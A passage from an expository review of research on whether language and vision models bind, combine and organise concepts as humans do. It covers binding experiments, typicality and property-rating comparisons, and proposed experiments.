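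In normal text all three cues lead to the same answer, so the researchers set up a test where they lead to different ones. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the model's vector at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieved the answer, and inserted it at the same place in the first. If the model follows position, it should now answer "jam", because Ann came second in the second text and jam is second in the first. If it follows the lexical cue, it should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the first text. If it follows the reflexive cue, it should answer "pie", which Ann loves in the second.

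With 20 groups, Google's Gemma 2 2B followed position almost entirely when the position was near the start or end of the list. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The researchers summarised this with a formula for the score of the *i*th candidate:

*Yᵢ* = *w*ₚ *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ[*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ[*i* = *r*]

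Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups the three cues point to, the *w*s are weights, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. *N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width *σ* is greatest around the middle of the list. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for agreement with the model's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every candidate the same probability (0.50).

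*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) attributes the blur to the model's internal addresses for facts, which crowd together in the middle of a list. But a blurred position needn't cause mistakes in ordinary text, where the other two cues still indicate the right answer. That may be why models can often handle lists much longer than they could using position alone.

Estimates of how many pairs a model can handle vary widely. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave open models lists that paired words with tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one pair. They looked for the list length at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its level with one pair to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 pairs to at least 24, the longest list in that test. The median was 3 for models built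 with methods from before 2023 and 16 for more recent ones. However, the numbers depend heavily on the set-up. OPT-1.3B, for example, reached its halfway point at 10 pairs in this test and at about 38 in a second version.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

A model that answers wrongly may still have the right answer in its vectors. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained a probe to read the correct task from a model's vectors. When models answered wrongly about a list of eight pairs, the probe found the right task about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. The researchers then pushed the model's vector towards the probe's answer whenever the model had answered differently. With six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. So some errors happen when the model retrieves information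 that its vectors contain, but for most errors the probe couldn't find the right answer either. The largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, got 98% correct on eight pairs, which left too few errors to analyse.

Some sentences are hard for language models even when they involve only two people. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) uses the example "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Asked what Bob prepares, a model should answer "drinks". This is difficult because Alice prepares the food and Bob consumes it, and the wording makes a model likely to store both facts at the word "food". GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters all had difficulty, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded.

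Bogdan and Lindsey looked for the cause in Qwen3-32B. While the model processes text about one person, its vectors also contain information about the previous person, in a separate form. The model uses this second copy to work out who came after Alice, or whether two neighbours have conflicting traits. It doesn't use the copy to answer a direct question such as "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though a probe can read the answer there. It is unknown how Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro get around this. People might also make mistakes on the sentence about food and drinks, so it would be useful to test them on it too.

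### Combinations the text only implies

People can combine concepts that never appear together as a phrase. If a text mentions "the blue color of this hat", they infer that the hat is blue. *Do Neural Language Models Compose Concepts the Way Humans Can?* (Rodriguez, Wang and Pylkkanen, 2024) tested whether language models do the same. The study gave each model a sentence followed by "This blue" and measured the probability of "hat" as the next word. If the model combines the concepts, that probability should be higher after "The blue color of this hat is lovely" than after "The blue lamp near this hat is lovely". Forty people rated how natural the same continuations were.

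The table shows how often judgements were correct for four kinds of sentence, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers classed the last two kinds as requiring inference.

| First sentence | People | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The color of the blue hats is lovely | 95% | 96% | 100% | 72% |
| You'll see that the hat is blue in color | 97% | 100% | 94% | 2% |
| The blue color of this hat is lovely | 90% | 86% | 19% | 16% |
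| The hat is surely a lovely blue color | 95% | 40% | 71% | 19% |

GPT-2 did best of the eight models, scoring 72% overall compared with 94% for people. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the two inferred kinds apparently count three times as much as the other two in the models' overall scores, whereas all four count equally in the human score. With equal weights, GPT-2 would score about 80%.

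GPT-2 large's score of 2% is a bigger problem. A model that couldn't tell whether the hat was blue should score about 50%. To score 2%, it must have consistently ranked the wrong sentence higher, even though the right one says outright that the hat is blue. The measure probably reflected something else, such as differences in wording between the paired sentences. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that these models can't make the inference.

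All eight models are also very old, and nobody seems to have published a retest with newer ones. Current models could presumably say what colour the hat is, but a model that handles stated properties well may still get inferred ones wrong. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports suggestive evidence that some models do better with stated properties and others with inferred ones.

### Why is binding harder in pictures?

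LLaMA 30B almost never confused two people's countries, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, put only 59% of properties on the right object in simple two-object prompts. A language model can evidently work out from the text which property belongs to whom, so early image generators probably lost much of this information between the text and the picture. But model size may explain part of the difference. Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder is far smaller than LLaMA 30B, and Feng and Steinhardt found clear binding tags only in sufficiently large models.

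Language models also have mixed vectors, so mixed vectors alone don't explain the difference. In one test from *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a text gave colours to two objects. At the word for one object, the other object's colours were almost as easy to read from the vectors as its own. The paper concludes that models look up a property again in the text when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a separate store.

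A question about Bob's lamp specifies what to look up. In a half-finished image, a region that could still become either the apple or the cup lacks that cue, so it may draw on both "red" and "blue". SynGen's repair in effect specifies which object's colour each region should use.

Systems that both interpret and generate images would allow a more direct test. A researcher could give one the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", ask what colour the cup is, and then have it draw the picture. If it answers "blue" but draws a red cup, it interpreted the sentence correctly and lost the binding while drawing. If it also answers incorrectly, the error began when it processed the text.

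## What would show that a model's concepts match human ones?

A system that answers "blue" when asked about the cup and then draws it red has combined the concepts correctly by one test and wrongly by another. Whether a model's concepts match human ones also depends on the test. There are at least four standards of match, and people's reluctance to agree that jungle ravens are birds shows how a model could meet one and fail the next:

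- **Same average answers:** People rate "Jungle ravens are birds" about a point and a half lower, out of ten, than "Ravens are birds". A model's ratings could fall by the same amount.
- **Same spread of answers:** Some people have no doubts about jungle ravens and others have many. A model that answered 8 every time could match the average but not the spread.
- **Same errors under the same conditions:** A short passage about the birds seems to remove most of people's doubt. A model with a human-like spread might be just as doubtful after reading it.
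- **Same internal process:** People seem to suspect that "jungle raven" is a nickname for something else. A model might give a lower rating only because the phrase is rare, and a higher one after the passage because the phrase is now familiar. It would meet the other three standards for a different reason.

Most direct comparisons test average answers, and they use single concepts, not combinations.

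### Which objects are alike?

The largest comparison used an odd-one-out task, in which people and models pick the object least like the other two. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 everyday objects from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google model that handles images. They compared these with 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had already made. For people and for each model, they found 66 dimensions that together predicted the choices. Most were easy to recognise, such as how closely an object relates to food or animals.

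Of these dimensions, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart, meaning a correlation above 0.4. A correlation that high across 1,854 objects would almost never arise by chance, but it is a weak threshold because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked. This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, which received only names and short definitions, but Gemini received the pictures. People also relied on more dimensions per object. Between 7 and 13 were enough to predict their choices nearly as well as all 66, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5.

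Those two models are now very old. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, gave a similar task to 77 open models, with 128 objects and 35,000 questions per model. Training to follow instructions was the best predictor of human-like judgements. Larger models also matched people better (a correlation of 0.45), but size made no significant difference once the analysis controlled for other features. Those features included the width of a model's layers, which accounts for much of its size, so this doesn't show that size is unimportant.

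A close match can also come from training on the task itself. Google DeepMind (2025) trained a "teacher" model on human odd-one-out choices, had it produce millions more, and then trained other vision models on those choices. The models' internal maps then separated animals from food much more clearly. Such training may be useful, but it isn't evidence that a model develops human-like concepts by itself.

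### Are some birds more typical than others?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, examined models' vectors instead of their answers. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies of typicality. Clusters of the vectors from more than 40 models resembled human categories fairly well, scoring about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But most models' vectors reflected typicality only weakly. If a model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, its vector for "bird" should be closer to its vector for "robin" than to its vector for "penguin". For most models, this closeness correlated with human typicality ratings at less than 0.2.

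The main typicality result uses the vectors that enter the model, before it has processed any context. The correlations were even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best. But the distance between two vectors may not reflect how the model would answer a question. Du and colleagues compared vector distances with models' choices in a small version of their task. For Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, similarities based on its choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70, while those based on vector distances correlated at only 0.42. For the text-only Llama 3.1, the two correlations were close (0.51 and 0.49). So models' answers may match human typicality judgments better than their vectors do.

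Shani and colleagues also concluded that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, at the cost of finer distinctions. They scored each way of sorting the items by

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

where a lower score is better. *I*(*X*; *C*) is how much an item's group reveals about which item it is. For 100 items in ten equal groups, this is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. *β* sets how much the distances count.

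The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories. But k-means, the clustering method, chooses groups to make those squared distances small, whereas people form categories for other purposes. Human categories would therefore be at a disadvantage even if the models' vectors reflected human concepts perfectly.

### Smelling a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Six of the 18 scales were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five were about moving parts of the body, such as how much people experience a flower by moving their torso. The other seven included how exciting a word is and how easy it is to imagine.

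For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of weaker agreement in 16 of 28 cases for the general scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. They suggest that text alone teaches a model little about bodily experience, and that training on images helps. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the models' ratings of how visual each word is correlated with average human ratings at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4, which was also trained on images. But the two models differ in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

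Matching the level of agreement between people is easier for a model than it sounds. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared consensus with independent quirks, and two people's ratings correlate at *r*. A model that gave the exact consensus would correlate with each person at √*r*, which is higher than *r*. If *r* is 0.36, for instance, that model would correlate with each person at 0.6. A model with quirks of its own could match the human figure of 0.36 even if its ratings correlated with the consensus at only 0.6.

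*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) compared a language model's answers with people's on 25 sensitive concepts, such as gender and addiction. For 22 of them, the model's answers were significantly closer to a typical person's than people's were to one another. But its answers varied less than people's on all 25. A model's closeness to individual people therefore doesn't show that it has the same range of concepts as a population.

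### Recognising a property without mentioning it

A model can also match people's averages on one task and not on another. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract concepts such as justice. In one experiment, models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to things like emotion, morality and colour. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people.

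In another task, the models listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four types: sensory or physical, emotional, social, and purely verbal. They tested whether the words that drew many answers of a given type from people also drew many from the models. The best correlation was about 0.38, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotional ones. On the 93 words that both tasks shared, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling in the rating task and 31.8% in the listing task.

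Translation can't be the main cause of the gap. The people in the listing experiment used German words and the models received English translations, but a second listing experiment with different words gave almost the same result (0.37 at best). Some of the gap may come from sorting the answers into types, since two of the researchers agreed on the type only 69% of the time. But replacing the automatic sorting with their own hardly changed the correlations.

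The same thing could happen with combinations. A model might rate "talks" as true of pet birds but leave it out when listing their properties. Research on emergent properties has asked people both to list properties and to rate them, so a comparison with models should use both tasks.

In *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs* (2023), Siddharth Suresh and colleagues used several tasks to estimate how people and models organise tools and reptiles. Estimates from different tasks agreed less for a single model than for people. If a model's apparent concepts change with the task, a match with human concepts on one task may not reliably predict a match on another.

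### One model is not a crowd

Language models' answers vary much less than people's. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times each. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", but only 31% of people in an older study named it first. For fruit, "orange" was people's second most common first answer, at 14%, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange".

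Pooling eight answers from each model could distort this, because each person counted only once. Parikh therefore also gave each model a single vote in 14 categories. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes on average, compared with 34% for people, and models and people had the same top answer in only five categories. (The people were American undergraduates who listed as many examples as they could, so the tasks weren't identical.)

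Increasing the randomness of a model's answers may not reproduce the variation among people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) studied words such as "only". The model reproduced the overall human pattern, but its answers stayed almost the same across a wide range of randomness settings. The paper points out that repeated answers from one model vary around a single judgement, whereas people differ in how they interpret the sentence. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that, in word association, Qwen2.5-32B behaved like one very typical person, while two smaller models behaved more like a group of people, though they still did not match one closely.

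People disagree about whether a fake reef is a reef, and that disagreement is part of the finding about how they combine concepts. A model that always gave the most common answer would not reproduce it.

### Errors and processing time

Vision-language models can fail at visual tasks that nearly everyone finds easy. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) reports that models given tests designed to detect brain damage had difficulty with tasks such as separating two overlapping shapes. This pattern of deficits is extremely rare in people. One suggested explanation is that captions often name objects but seldom describe the exact size and position of lines. So even if a model makes the same kinds of errors as a hurried person on one visual task, that doesn't imply its vision is human-like in general.

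Evidence about internal processes comes mainly from comparing a model's layers with stages of human reading. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) found that predictions from early layers best matched quick measures, such as how long people first look at a word. Later layers better matched a slower task in which readers choose the next word. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) used the layers' vectors instead of their predictions. Vectors from early layers predicted the length of first looks better than surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, but surprisal better predicted total reading time.

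*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) measures how deep in the network a model's prediction settles on a word, and finds that this depth also predicts reading time. This is the closest thing to a reaction time for a model that takes the same number of steps for every word. But these are correlations, and the same words can be hard for two systems for different reasons. None of these studies tested whether the layer at which "white" appears in a vector for "peeled apple" predicts how long people take to confirm that peeled apples are white.

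### What does a resemblance show?

Researchers who find human-like behaviour in models often conclude that people and models share principles of representation. Du and colleagues argue that because people and models learn from such different inputs, the statistics of their data cannot fully explain why they converge. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) holds that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting text alone. It reports that the resulting representations predict human judgements and resemble patterns of brain activity. Shared errors would be particularly good evidence for this view, because nobody trains a model to make them. Campbell and colleagues use this kind of evidence when they argue that binding errors reveal reusable features.

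Representations can be similar for reasons other than meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the vectors of different models and found an alignment of 0.38 for lists of real words and 0.31 for lists of nonsense words. Comparisons between models and people need a similar baseline.

A more sceptical view is that a model's output resembles people's because the model learned from human writing, and that the resemblance reveals little about the model's concepts. Shani and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that statistical associations between items and category names are enough for fluent text but lack the structure of human concepts. Xu and colleagues' results are also consistent with it, since people seldom write about how much they use their torso to experience a flower.

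But people also learn concepts from words. Hampton says in *Concepts in human adults* that everything he knows about malaria comes from verbal accounts. If he still has the concept, learning from text can't by itself disqualify a model. A sceptic also has to explain why models differ from people, and from one another, when they list properties. *Machine individuality* (2026) attributes 16.9% of the variation in models' word ratings to stable preferences of particular models about particular words. The ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.48 to 0.67 on average. Different training could explain these differences, but then the models' output reflects more than human text.

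Fodor's followers can reject the evidence from typicality. On his view, "bird" and "pet" are concepts, while the belief that robins are especially good birds belongs to a stereotype. Matching typicality ratings would show only that people and models have similar stereotypes. Hampton describes the philosopher Georges Rey's related distinction between a concept and people's "conception" of it. If the concept of a cat is just what people commonly believe about cats, people can't all be wrong about what a cat is. But people were wrong when they classed whales as fish.

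This distinction is reasonable, but it makes it hard to say what counts as evidence about a model's concepts. Category membership seems a better test than typicality, yet people's judgements of membership also depend on appearance. Hampton's chapter describes a study in which students read about a bird that came to look like an insect after toxic contamination. Most judged that it was no longer a bird. Fodor could reply that the students were wrong about the animal but still had the concept of a bird. We would then have to allow that a model could make the same mistake and still have the concept.

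### If a failure disappears

Early image generators often put colours on the wrong objects, but recent ones rarely do so with simple prompts. Even if a better text encoder or a larger model removes an error, the error may still have reflected a problem with the earlier model's concepts.

If models and people share principles of representation, a larger model might make fewer binding errors only because it can handle more objects before it fails. People also stop making most binding errors when they have time to look, without changing how they represent colour and shape. On this view, the model's errors should return in more crowded scenes and mostly involve objects with features in common. Defenders of the view would need to say in advance how crowded the scene must be, because otherwise they could respond to every success by adding more objects.

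If the sceptical view is right, models should come to resemble people as they learn more from text. The evidence is mixed, and getting better at predicting text doesn't always make a model more human-like. In Chlapanis and colleagues' experiments, larger models gave more human-like ratings but not more human-like lists. *The Depth of a Prediction* cites a finding that, within a family of models, surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well. Perhaps larger models have learned so much text that they assign high probability to words most readers don't expect.

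For Fodor, how much a failure matters depends on its kind. A model that begins to rate robins as better birds than penguins has gained a stereotype. A model that can represent "a red cube and a blue sphere" but not "a blue cube and a red sphere" has a more serious problem, because his argument for concepts rests on people's ability to recombine them. If a new encoder fixes this, the earlier failure is still evidence about how the old system combined concepts, though not about what it knew about cubes.

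To judge whether an error reflected a model's concepts, it is most useful to ask what the repair changed. SynGen corrected many misplaced colours without teaching the generator anything about apples or cups, so those errors were poor evidence about its concepts of them. If a new encoder instead makes "an unripe apple" come out green, the system may have learned that unripe apples are green. In that case, the earlier red apple did reflect a gap in its concept, at least in the part that guided the drawing. Improvement from scale alone can't distinguish these cases, because a larger model usually has both more knowledge and more capacity to keep objects distinct.

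### Experiments that could separate the positions

One experiment would pair human reaction times with changes to a model's internal features. It could build on the finding that people who have just read "cherry swan" recognise "white" slightly more slowly than "red". The difference is small, so the experiment would need many participants and perhaps a hundred new phrases. Researchers could then give the same phrases to an open model and proceed as follows:

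1. Find the internal features for the gained property and the lost one, and the layers at which each becomes active.
2. Strengthen the feature for the lost property, such as white, and measure how much less willing the model becomes to call the swan red.
3. Test whether this effect is largest for the phrases with the largest human delays, after controlling for how often the words occur together in text.

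The relationship should remain under that control if people and models share a way of replacing properties, and mostly disappear if the resemblance comes from word associations. On Fodor's view, suppressing the features for white, feathers and a long neck should change what the model expects of a swan, but not whether it counts the thing as a swan or infers that it is a bird. If membership instead declined gradually as more properties were suppressed, those properties would seem to be part of the model's concept.

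Such changes are possible but imprecise. Chlapanis and colleagues strengthened a feature related to social meaning in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the share of social properties in the model's lists rose by 14.7%. Some of the features they used also responded to unrelated words. Suppressing a feature for "white" might therefore also change what a model says about snow, weddings and blank paper, so the experiment would need unrelated phrases as a control.

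Changing the training text would test the sceptical view more directly. A researcher could train two small models on the same text, but remove every passage that describes peeled apples or their colour from the second model's copy. That copy would still explain that peeling removes the skin and that apple flesh is white. If the second model still inferred that peeled apples are white, it couldn't be repeating a description of them. People could take an equivalent test with an invented fruit, which would show whether they and the model find the same inferences difficult.

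A researcher could also adapt Google DeepMind's method to train a vision-language model to match people's similarity judgements for single objects, and then test it on combinations absent from the training data. If the model began to accept things as "sports which are games" that it didn't consider sports, the overextension would probably come from how it represents the separate concepts. If nothing changed, a match on single objects would be a poor guide to how a model combines concepts. A second model, trained for equally long on shuffled judgements, would show whether any change came from the human pattern or just from more training.
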